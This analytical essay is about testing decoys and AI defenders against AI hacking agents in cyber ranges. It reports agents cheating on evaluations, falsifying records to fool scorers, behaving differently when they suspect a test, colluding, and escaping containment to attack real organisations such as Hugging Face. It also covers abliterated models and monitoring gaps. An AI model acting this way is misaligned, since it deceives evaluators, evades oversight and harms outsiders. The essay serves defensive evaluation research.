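Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that ranges with AI defenders will resist saturation, but this depends on attackers and defenders improving equally. AI models may improve more slowly as defenders than as attackers, in which case the ranges would still become too easy, but later.

Several studies show that AI defenders have been weak at parts of the job. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), the study of attack-and-defence CTFs that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite, defenders fixed weaknesses in 54.3% of cases, while attackers gained entry in 28.3%. But the defenders' success rate fell to 23.9% when their services also had to stay available, and to 15.2% when they had to prevent every intrusion. Only the 54.3% rate differed significantly from the attackers' rate.

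*SecRespond* (2026) gave 23 leading models the disk contents of ten computers after a break-in, along with security alerts. The models reliably found the problems the alerts pointed to, but struggled to find intrusions that had triggered no alert. No model fully detected and repaired the damage on any of the ten computers. Like the all-or-nothing CTF scores of 2024, this demanding standard could hide a lot of partial progress.

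*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) compared how extra spending affects attack and defense. DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1% of Cybench tasks with a limit of $0.80 per attempt and 86.4% with a limit of $2.10. On questions about past intrusions recorded in a company's logs, raising the limit from $2.10 to $4.20 improved its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%.

The two comparisons cover different ranges of spending, so attack performance might also have stopped improving beyond $2.10. The defensive questions have been public since 2017, and models could answer many of them without looking at the logs. A model that gains little from extra spending could still gain a lot from better training. On the same defensive questions, GPT-5.5 scored 81.0% and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.4%. We can't compare their attacking skill in the same way because GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of 117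 attempts at the offensive tasks.

The evidence shows that AI defenders have serious weaknesses, but not that they are improving more slowly than attackers. Evaluators could test this by running old and new attackers against old and new defenders in every combination. Wallace and colleagues did this with successive versions of their prompt-injection attacker and the models it trained against. Later attackers did better against nearly every version of the defender. A similar test on cyber ranges would show which side is gaining and whether new defenders still stop old attacks.

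### Where the comparison with machine learning breaks down

Attackers have fewer chances to experiment on a network than on a language model. Nasr and colleagues describe a well-known automated attack on language models that makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, a total of 256,000, to find one short piece of text. An agent that tried anything similar on a real login page would lock the account almost at once. Wei and colleagues call such a target stateful, meaning that it keeps the effects of earlier attempts, and they allow the attacker a single run against it.

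Defenders who write traps can buy access to the same models that attackers use and test traps in private for as long as they like. The results of adaptive attacks on language models may therefore apply more directly to traps that target an agent than to agents that target a network. But defenders don't know which model or harness they will face, and Jain and colleagues' replays suggest that a trap tuned to one model often fails on another.

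Defenders can also benefit from memory of earlier rounds. In most of Jain and colleagues' contests, the defending model started each round with no memory of the previous one. When it kept the conversation history, the attacker's success rate fell from 57% to 31%. A security team that recognises a returning attacker has a similar advantage, and a test that resets the defender after every attempt removes it.

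Time and money also matter more on a network. Nasr and colleagues want to know whether a defence can be beaten at all, so they don't consider it secure even if beating it takes a day on a cluster of graphics processors. For a company under attack, a day's delay may be enough to find the intruder and cut off access. A decoy could therefore be worth buying even if every well-prepared agent eventually gets past it, provided somebody responds to its alarm.

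Finally, network defenders can remove some weaknesses completely. A company that deletes an exposed password closes that route even to an attacker who knows about the deletion. By contrast, no known method makes an image classifier or a language model immune to manipulation, so its defenders have to keep adapting. A proper fix keeps working when attackers learn about it, but a decoy may not, so evaluators need to retest decoys as attackers' knowledge grows.

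## Telling an effect of deception from a flaw in the test

If an agent succeeds less often after a tester adds decoys, the decoys may have stopped it. But the agent may also have refused the task, run out of time, or succeeded in a way the scoring software missed. Testers can't distinguish these cases from the success rate alone, so they have to record more with a defended target than with a passive one and compare the results with control runs.

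### What to record

| Measure | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Real objectives reached | Whether the attack succeeded | An agent that breaks into a copy may be just as skilled but scores zero |
| Decoys touched | How much the agent exposed itself | An agent can touch a decoy without believing it is real |
| Time to first alarm | How soon a defender could have known | Instructions to explore everything bring the alarm forward |
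| Time from alarm to objective | How long the defender had to respond | It exists only for runs that reached the objective |
| Time and money spent | What the attack cost | Totals can include work the agent did after reaching the objective |
| Harm to legitimate users | Whether an organisation could keep the defence running | Most ranges have no real users |

Measures that leave out some of the runs can make a good defence look bad. One such measure is the share of compromises in which an alarm came first, which was 95.9% in Tracebit's canary tests. Suppose that in 100 runs without a trap, agents compromise the network 90 times, and an alarm comes first in 81 of them (90%). Adding a trap then stops 80 of those 81 attacks. An alarm comes first in only one of the ten remaining compromises, so the share falls to 10% even though the trap prevented most of the attacks. Counting compromises without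 a prior alarm avoids this problem, because there are nine per 100 runs with or without the trap.

The average time to an objective has the same weakness. With one of the nine traps in Tracebit's October study, GPT-5.6 Cyber reached an objective in only 4 of 10 runs, and the published average covers only those four. If each of the other six counted as the full two hours, the average for all ten would be at least 72 minutes. Reporting how many runs had reached an objective after five minutes, half an hour and so on is clearer.

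Cost per objective depends heavily on which models the tester includes. Tracebit found that it rose 23-fold across six models with all nine traps in place. For Astra, the most successful of them, average spending per run rose from $5.55 to $21.77, while objectives reached fell from 2.4 to 1.1. Each objective cost about $2.30 without the traps and $20 with them, a rise of less than ninefold. The figure is undefined for a model that never reaches an objective.

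Harm to legitimate users includes services that stop working, which an availability score would detect, and false alarms. Tracebit says that its customers' authorised AI agents already set off canaries. In a range with no simulated staff or authorised agents, every alarm would look correct.

### Control runs

Tracebit's *Inside the Tracebit Deception Factory* (November 2026) describes how the company compares runs with and without a trap in an automated cyber range on AWS. The range can run 120 separate copies of a simulated company at once, each with access roles for software, operational documents, backups and working code that fit together. The most complex scenario imitates a pharmaceutical company, which an agent takes roughly 15 to 20 minutes to compromise fully without deception.

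Each control run uses the same model, provider, prompt and time budget as the run with the trap. The provider matters because two companies that offer the same model may filter it differently. Dawson and Wood found that an intermediary's filter stopped GPT-5.6 Sol from issuing commands. Testers should alternate runs with and without the trap, or do both at the same time, because a provider can change its filters from one week to the next.

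If the defender also fixed real weaknesses, the test needs another control with the same fixes but no decoys. The fixes alone can stop every attack, as they did in Ghifiardi's hardened condition.

*Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues, 2026) adds controls for the agent's skill and the decoy's quality. In its main test, an agent attacks a honeypot in which a language model imitates one of 16 web applications. There is no real system behind the honeypot, so the attack can't succeed however skilled the agent is. The same agent, with the same prompt and settings, also attacks real versions of the applications, some vulnerable and some secure. The vulnerable versions test whether it can carry out the attack, and the secure ones test whether it gives up when it should. Both are also used to measure how often it mistakes a real application for a honeypot.

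The honeypot has to pass ordinary functional tests of the application it imitates. If it fails them, an agent might leave because the application seems broken, and the tester could wrongly conclude that the agent had detected the deception.

These controls help interpret Honeyval's results. The honeypots received an average of 78.5 requests per attack, compared with 30.7 for simple fixed-rule honeypots, and in most cases well under 40% of agents identified them as honeypots. A long attack could mean that the honeypot was convincing or that the agent was slow to give up on any target. The evidence of deception is stronger if the agent gives up quickly on a secure real application but spends much longer on the honeypot.

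### How many runs are enough?

An agent that fails in all ten runs could still succeed fairly often in the long run. A confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the results. Wilson's method, which works well for small samples, calculates the 95% interval for k successes in n runs as

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n),

where p = k/n and z = 1.96. With no successes, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit simplifies to z² ÷ (n + z²), or about 3.84 ÷ (n + 3.84). For ten runs that is 3.84 ÷ 13.84, or 28%.

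| Successes | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% to 28% |
| 0 of 20 | 0% | 0% to 16% |
| 0 of 40 | 0% | 0% to 9% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 11% to 60% |
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 49% to 94% |
| 13 of 70 | 19% | 11% to 29% |
| 70 of 71 | 99% | 92% to 99.8% |

Other standard methods give an upper limit between 26% and 31% for 0 successes in 10 attempts. A tester would need 73 failures in a row to bring Wilson's limit below 5%, and 381 to bring it below 1%.

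The last two rows show Tracebit's October results with and without its nine added traps. Their intervals are too far apart for chance to explain the difference. The rows with 8 of 10 and 3 of 10 show the results for Astra and Claude Opus with the traps, and those intervals overlap. The 0 of 40 result combines four models, so the 9% limit applies to their average. The limit for any one of them is still 28%.

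Tracebit runs each technique ten times on each model, so it can detect only large effects. If an agent succeeds in 9 of 10 control runs, its success rate has to fall to 3 of 10 with the trap for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If it fell to 5 of 10, the tester couldn't rule out chance, because a difference at least that large would occur about 14% of the time even if the trap had no effect.

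Testing many traps produces some false discoveries. Nine traps on seven models make 63 comparisons, and if none of the traps worked, an average of as many as three comparisons would still pass the usual 5% significance threshold. Tracebit's engineers can test a prototype within minutes, then improve it, drop it or build it into the product. The prototypes they keep will include some that did well by chance, so a fair estimate of a trap's effect needs new runs after the engineers have chosen it.

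The same arithmetic applies to legitimate users. Roh and colleagues' automated visitor never ended up on the fake copy of the application in 117 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.2%. At that upper limit, 320 people a day would end up on the fake copy of a site with 10,000 daily visitors.

More runs on one network reduce uncertainty only about that network. A thousand runs in Tracebit's simulated company would give a precise estimate for that company, but the estimate could still be wrong for a hospital with different software and decoys.

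### Failures unrelated to the defence

An agent may fail because it lacks the skill to carry out the attack, which is easy to overlook when testers use a modified model to avoid refusals. Tracebit's *Context Bombs Against Abliterated AI Models* (September 2026) describes tests of abliterated models, which are edited so that they no longer refuse requests. Across 82 attacks, the original Qwen3.8-27B gained administrator access in 20.5% of runs and the abliterated versions in 2.3%. These percentages are consistent with 8 successes in 39 runs and 1 in 43.

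Editing the model had apparently damaged its hacking ability. An agent with a 2.3% success rate would fail all of its 40 runs about 39% of the time even without defences, so a tester who saw only the abliterated versions failing in a network full of traps might wrongly attribute the failures to the traps. Tracebit also reports that a new canary text stopped both the original and the abliterated model without causing a refusal. The evidence for this has to come from agents that stopped after reading the text, because the abliterated model's success rate was already too low to fall much.

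Refusals cause a similar error when the tested model still has its safeguards, so testers need to report them separately, along with blocks by the provider.

When a test limits an agent's time, money or steps, a deception that only slows the agent can appear to stop it. Tracebit's two-hour limit may have had this effect. Honeyval allowed $10 for each attack, and also limited the researchers' own agent to 50 steps and two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, to one hour. If a honeypot took ten seconds to answer, the wait would use up some of the hour but no extra steps, so slow answers would look more effective against the commercial agents.

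Traces of earlier runs distort results in the other direction, by making an attack easier. While building its range, Tracebit found that agents were using footholds left by earlier agents. If the control runs came last, they would benefit most from these footholds, and the trap would look more effective than it was. If the runs with the trap came last, the footholds could hide a real effect. Tracebit now starts every run in a blank copy of the environment. Real agents can also build on earlier intrusions, as one did in RAND's re-test, but comparing two conditions requires the same starting point in both.

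Tracebit's agents also completed attacks that its scoring code did not recognise. Missed successes lower the score, and they can create an apparent effect of deception if they are more common in one condition. For example, if a trap keeps an agent away from the usual route and the agent breaks in by a route the programmers did not expect, the software would record a successful defence. Scoring by the final result, such as whether the agent read the protected data, reduces this risk because it does not depend on the route.

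### Successes that should not count

Scoring software can also accept a success that does not involve the skill the test is meant to measure. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (2025), define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it works in practice, in a way that invalidates the measurement. Their employer, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, the US standards agency, used an AI tool to search its old evaluation logs for examples.

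On Cybench, at least 0.3% of all logged results came from OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 looking up published solutions on the internet. In at least 4.8% of results on CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, the agent succeeded by overloading the target server until it crashed, rather than by exploiting the intended weakness. The scoring software checked only whether the server had stopped responding. CAISI also found that it had accidentally left a Cybench flag in a configuration file that agents could read. Failed attempts were much more common. Every model that CAISI checked for flag-guessing tried it on at least one Cybench task, and none guessed correctly.

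These rates are low, but they matter more when the tester wants to measure a defence. Suppose an agent succeeds legitimately in 40% of runs and by crashing the server in another 5%. A trap that stopped every legitimate attack would lower the score from 45% to 5%, so the tester would slightly underestimate the trap's effect. If the tester instead added useless decoys together with a limit on request rates, and the limit stopped only the crashes, the decoys would seem to have a small effect.

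The evaluations of AgentSnare and of Roh and colleagues' defence both used tasks from CVE-Bench. CAISI reports that the benchmark's developers have released an update that closes several loopholes. Readers of any study based on CVE-Bench should still check how the researchers confirmed break-ins.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) looks for attempts to cheat, defined as actions outside the task's scope or against its rules. It finds that every model tested tried to cheat in some of its cyber evaluations. The attempts included searching for solutions online, attacking systems other than the target and probing the evaluation software for the answer. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, one of the five models. This rate can't be compared directly with CAISI's 0.3% and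 4.8%, which count only cheating that worked.

AISI's staff review transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and to the best of their knowledge no successful cheating has inflated a published score. But the attempts at cheating show that a score is hard to trust without such a review. AISI says that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent evaluator.

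#### Defences may encourage cheating

An agent that cannot solve a task legitimately has more reason to cheat. After AISI misconfigured a task and made it unsolvable, the model persistently tried to cheat, even running code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. CAISI cites an experiment in which some leading models cheated in most cases when given deliberately impossible versions of common benchmarks. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that attackers blocked by a defender attacked the range's own infrastructure.

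A strong defence could increase cheating, which would make the defence look weaker than it is. Testers should compare how much cheating occurs with and without the defence instead of assuming that the amounts are equal.

Evaluators also have to decide which successes count. An agent that logs in to a company's monitoring system with a factory password has used a weakness that a real attacker could use, but an agent that reads the defender's instructions because both agents share a computer has exploited a flaw in the test. CAISI argues that validity depends on what the evaluator intended, not on whether the model knew it was breaking a rule. Unclear rules make comparisons unfair, because a model that respects the purpose of a task scores lower than one that takes a shortcut.

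#### Reading the logs

Asking an agent whether it cheated is unreliable. In AISI's tests, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and some called it allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. Questions about deception have the same limits, so the commands an agent ran are better evidence of whether a decoy fooled it than what it says afterwards.

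Reading every log by hand soon becomes impractical. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a test with 6,390 runs, many with transcripts of more than 10,000 words. CAISI gives an AI reviewer a list of known kinds of cheating, with examples, and asks it to flag cases where cheating led directly to a solution. People then check the successful cases. Such a reviewer could also look for refusals, missed successes and signs that the agent had recognised a decoy. AI reviewers will miss some cases, so both CAISI and AISI treat their counts as minimums.

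### When the agent suspects a test

A decoy can also make a model suspect that it is being tested. This was a problem in Tracebit's early work, when agents noticed that the AWS environment was fake. Tracebit says that a local setup or a nearly empty AWS account produces bad data, and it now makes its simulated companies realistic enough to fool an agent.

Recent models very often consider whether they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, so the figure doesn't show how often a decoy in a cyber range would make a model suspect a test.

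Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is much lower because it measures something narrower. Cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, explains that the company looked for signs in the model's internal activity that awareness of a test had influenced a real choice. It found them in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. Without that estimate, an evaluator can't tell whether a score is too high or too low.

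#### What the model thinks the test measures

An OpenAI study suggests that a model's behavior in a test depends more on what it thinks the test measures than on whether it knows it is being tested. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its score. A correct description of what the evaluation measured raised the score considerably, while an incorrect one lowered it.

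One result seems to conflict with this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, Peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, then added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers only one task. The added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the result may be consistent with Hsu and Arnesen's.

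Many hacking agents are told to find a flag, which already makes it clear that they are in an exercise. A decoy could still change how they interpret that exercise. A model that finds a suspiciously convenient password might treat the exercise as a test of restraint and leave the password alone. It would then touch fewer decoys and perhaps reach fewer objectives. The tester might attribute the avoided decoys to good judgement and the missed objectives to poor hacking ability, when both resulted from the model misreading the task.

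#### Suspicion can also make a model bolder

AISI saw this in July 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a cyber evaluation by tampering with software they might use. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model had wrongly reasoned that these people were simulated. In simulated repeats of the evaluation, it often reached the same conclusion for invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

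A model saying it is in a test is weak evidence about why it acted as it did. AISI's full report notes that some models say they are in a simulation even in real use. It advises evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Testers shouldn't discard every run in which an agent mentions being tested. If decoys mainly make careful agents suspicious, the remaining runs would come mostly from careless agents, and the decoys would appear to fool a larger share of agents than they do. It is safer to keep all the runs and report how often agents voiced suspicion with and without decoys.

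Reviewers should record an attacking agent's suspicion of a honeypot separately from its suspicion of a test. An agent that suspects a honeypot on a real network has good reason to leave, so its departure is a genuine effect of the decoy. An agent that leaves because it thinks an evaluator is measuring its restraint might have stayed on a real network.

Testers can make the conditions more alike by telling every agent, whether or not it faces decoys, that it is in an authorised test of hacking ability. An agent that finds a decoy then learns less about whether it is being tested or why. The results would still be relevant to real attacks, because a criminal can tell an agent the same thing.

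## Containment, cost and the publication of test details

Telling an agent that it is in an authorised test doesn't keep it within the test's boundaries. In the summer of 2026, agents in several evaluations attacked real companies and people. This raises a serious practical objection to stronger defences, because an agent that can't get past a defender may try to bypass the exercise.

### When agents leave the test

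Some blocked attackers targeted the cyber range's own infrastructure. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues don't report how often this happened with and without a defender, so the effect of blocking on this behavior is unknown.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a more serious case, in which seven models attacked two cyber ranges in 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the worst incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human maintainer refused it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

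Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. The difference between models is less certain than it looks because some later agents reused what an earlier agent had left online.

AISI had given these agents open internet access, as a capable human attacker would have, so they did not have to escape containment. It had also not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without exceeding its scope, but some agents behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed. The activity began on July 25. AISI noticed it on July 28 and stopped all the runs within about an hour.

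The other major incident, also in July, began in OpenAI tests that were supposed to be closed to the internet. The tests used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must attack a piece of software through one specified weakness. Agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated with OpenAI's permission. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had communicated, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Most were trying to learn how the test was scored.

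Impossible tasks drove much of this behaviour. The benchmark's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or about 22%, and that these accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

#### What the incidents imply for deceptive targets

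No decoys or live defenders appear in either account, so neither incident is evidence that deception makes agents leave a test. The incidents do add to the concern that a strong defence could encourage cheating, because an attacker's task is close to impossible once the defender has closed every way in.

A convincing decoy could have the opposite effect. An agent that thinks it is making progress inside a fake system has less reason to look elsewhere, and one that wrongly believes it has succeeded may stop. Control runs would show which effect is larger.

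Counterattacking targets carry an additional risk because they are designed to change what the agent does. OpenAI found that its agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed to them. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then did so when another agent told it to. Such an agent might also follow a trap's false lead out of the range, so testers should ensure that no lead points to a real person, company or address.

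US guidance might not count such a case as an incident. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise its operator's limits. An action directed by an adversarial source does not count as uninstructed, and a trap that steers an agent is arguably such a source. Evaluators who use these traps should therefore record every out-of-scope action, whatever prompted it.

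#### Keeping agents inside

Instructions alone offer weak protection. ExploitGym instructed agents to use only the specified weakness. Many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but Wijk and colleagues found that such concerns very rarely limited the agents' actions.

Isolation is stronger, but OpenAI's agents escaped it by combining previously unknown flaws. Evaluators therefore also need to monitor runs as they happen. OpenAI had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning but did not run it on these evaluations. The company estimates that the version in use by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had tuned its monitors to this kind of behaviour during the investigation.

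Evaluators also have to keep their records out of the agents' reach. In at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, all from small experiments, Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence that agents had falsified the record to fool an automated scorer. In a test with decoys, falsified records could make it impossible to tell whether a decoy had fooled the agent.

Some safeguards would interfere with a capability test. OpenAI found that running its models with ChatGPT's normal harness and system prompt could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. An evaluator can't simply adopt that setup, because it might also discourage the attack the test is meant to measure.

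AISI's response suggests that evaluators can make substantial improvements within about two months. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it was able to resume most testing by October 1. By then it had restricted internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs evaluations. It had also promised to check that each task can be solved by the intended route. A range with a live defender needs that check during the run as well as before it, because the defender can make a solvable task impossible.

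Evaluators need containment even if they test agents only against passive targets, although a strong defence may make it more urgent. In October 2026, agents in another organisation's alignment evaluation probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026). That month, US agencies issued voluntary guidance on securing test environments, which Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, describes as the federal government's most detailed on the subject.

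### What defenders cost

Skilled human defenders are scarce, and a 15-hour attack needs someone on duty throughout. AI defenders are much cheaper. In the one-hour sessions that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran, a central AI defender cost between $1.31 and $6.41, depending on the model and the network. They tested no human defenders, so they have no comparable figure for people.

The table scales those costs to 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median time on Zero Energy. It assumes that an AI defender's costs rise in proportion to time and that a person costs $100 an hour.

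| Defence | Rough cost for one 15.4-hour attack |
|---|---|
| Fixed decoys | Almost nothing once in place |
| One central AI defender | $20 to $99 |
| A separate AI defender on each of 30 machines | $33 to $970 |
| One human defender at a time | $1,540 |

Twelve attacks on Zero Energy would cost about $2,000. Defence would add between $240 and $1,200 with a central AI defender, or about $18,500 with a person. The AI figures come from older models on simpler networks, but even if they were several times too low, AI would still usually be cheaper than a person.

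Fixed decoys cost little to run, but designing them and replacing outdated ones takes work.

Reviewing the logs can cost more than running the attacks. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of free model credits from OpenAI in six days, or roughly $300 for each transcript. They were studying an unusually complicated incident and had a huge archive of messages to analyse, so a routine review should be much cheaper. Evaluators should still budget for this work, especially if the test has decoys and a defender whose actions also need checking.

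#### Making results comparable

An agent's score against one defender may say little about how it would do against others. Suppose its success rate averages 50% across all the defenders it might meet, but varies between them with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If a tester runs the agent n times against each of m randomly chosen defenders, the standard error of the average success rate is

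√(0.04/m + 0.21/(mn)).

The 0.04 comes from differences between defenders (0.2²), and the 0.21 comes from chance variation among runs against the same defender. With 100 runs against a single defender, the standard error is about 21 percentage points, and more runs against that defender would barely reduce it. Ten runs against each of ten defenders would bring it down to about 8 points.

A tester can easily create ten AI defenders with different models or instructions, while ten human teams would be hard to find. The tester could then reserve human teams for occasional checks that the AI defenders behave realistically.

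Live defence can also lengthen a run enough to expose flaws in the harness. In sessions of more than eight hours, the attackers that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested began to lose passwords and notes when the harness condensed their records, and they repeated earlier work. The defended attack on the company network took over 12 hours, so memory loss may explain some of the delay credited to the defender.

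Passive tests have similar problems. On a commercial practice network with no defender, 8 of 10 runs with Claude Opus 4.5 ended early because of lost connections or other technical faults.

### Publishing or withholding the details

Published details of a test can help an agent if they are in its training data, or if it can get online during the test. The ExploitGym agents used the benchmark's public paper and code to work out correct answers without solving the tasks. They also read that the scorer would check how an agent had obtained its answer, so some kept attacking Hugging Face for days after finding one. OpenAI's version had no such check, and the answer they already had would have passed.

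Results are hard to trust when the test details are secret. If a company reports that an unpublished trap stopped nine out of ten agents, outsiders can't tell whether the agents still had a fair chance of reaching the real objective. A secret benchmark could also contain as many impossible tasks as ExploitGym without readers knowing.

Evaluators have tried several compromises. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran some experiments on an open-source platform, which makes them easier to repeat. For their most realistic tests, they used unpublished scenarios from CYBER RANGES and left identifying details out of the paper. They also cite projects that keep tests fresh by using live competitions, generating variants of old tasks, or moving known weaknesses into different software.

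An evaluator could write a large set of similar decoys, publish a random half and hold back the rest. If a later model avoids 80% of the published decoys but only 50% of the unpublished ones, it has probably learned about the published ones specifically. Outsiders could use the published half to judge whether the decoys were reasonable, and the evaluator could release the other half when it retired the test.

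Another option is to give outside reviewers restricted access, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face investigation. It let the investigators read unredacted transcripts on its premises and could remove non-public information from their report. In return, they could say publicly whether it had removed anything important. But the roughly 285 transcripts they first received covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI later supplied a set that covered more than 90%, and the investigators substantially revised their report. Reviewers of a secret test would likewise need a way to check that they had seen every run, including those in which the trap failed.

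Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, as saying that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". AISI published its own incident so that others could learn from it, and NIST, NSA and CISA include public information-sharing among their ten recommended practices. Delangue, AISI and the agencies were all discussing incidents or AI safety in general, so an evaluator can agree with them, publish its methods, results and mistakes, and still keep the wording of its current traps private.

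### Ranges that train attackers

A range with a live defender could also be a good place to train an attacking agent, because the agent could practise against a realistic opponent and learn from every failure. Researchers already train attackers and defenders together in simulations. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite one project in which this made defenders better at withstanding sophisticated attacks, and another that looked for the training method that produced the most capable attackers. Those agents chose from a fixed list of abstract moves, and their skills did not transfer to real networks. Language-model agents use real tools on real software, so what they learn is more likely to transfer.

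Training can also teach habits that nobody intended. In a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, agents increasingly probed their test environment for ways to cheat, and the training reinforced this behavior. OpenAI thinks this reinforcement may have made the model more likely to use similar techniques in its cyber evaluations. A range that rewarded an agent for evading a defender might similarly teach it to evade an evaluator's monitoring.

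Some evidence suggests that AI can learn to defend without becoming good at attack. The small model alias2-mini captured none of the 164 flags on eight test networks when attacking, but on two of those networks it stopped Opus 4.6 as often as another copy of Opus 4.6 did. However, its complete successes there came from blocking nearly all connections, which takes little understanding of attackers. It defended poorly on the more realistic company network.

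According to Axios, OpenAI argued after the Hugging Face incident that models with advanced hacking skills could help security teams find and fix weaknesses before attackers use them. In August it warned that others might deliberately use comparable capabilities for attacks, and that open-source models would soon have them. Delangue wants every defender to have broad access to AI. The US agencies wrote their voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, which would include a company that trained agents on a defended range.

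Keeping a range secret may do less to prevent misuse than controlling the agents trained on it. Criminals can already download open-source ranges and honeypots, but building a realistic range and training a capable attacker on it takes money and skill. Stealing a trained agent would let them skip that work. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI quarantined the weights (the files needed to run a model) of the model mainly responsible and restricted even its own researchers' access.
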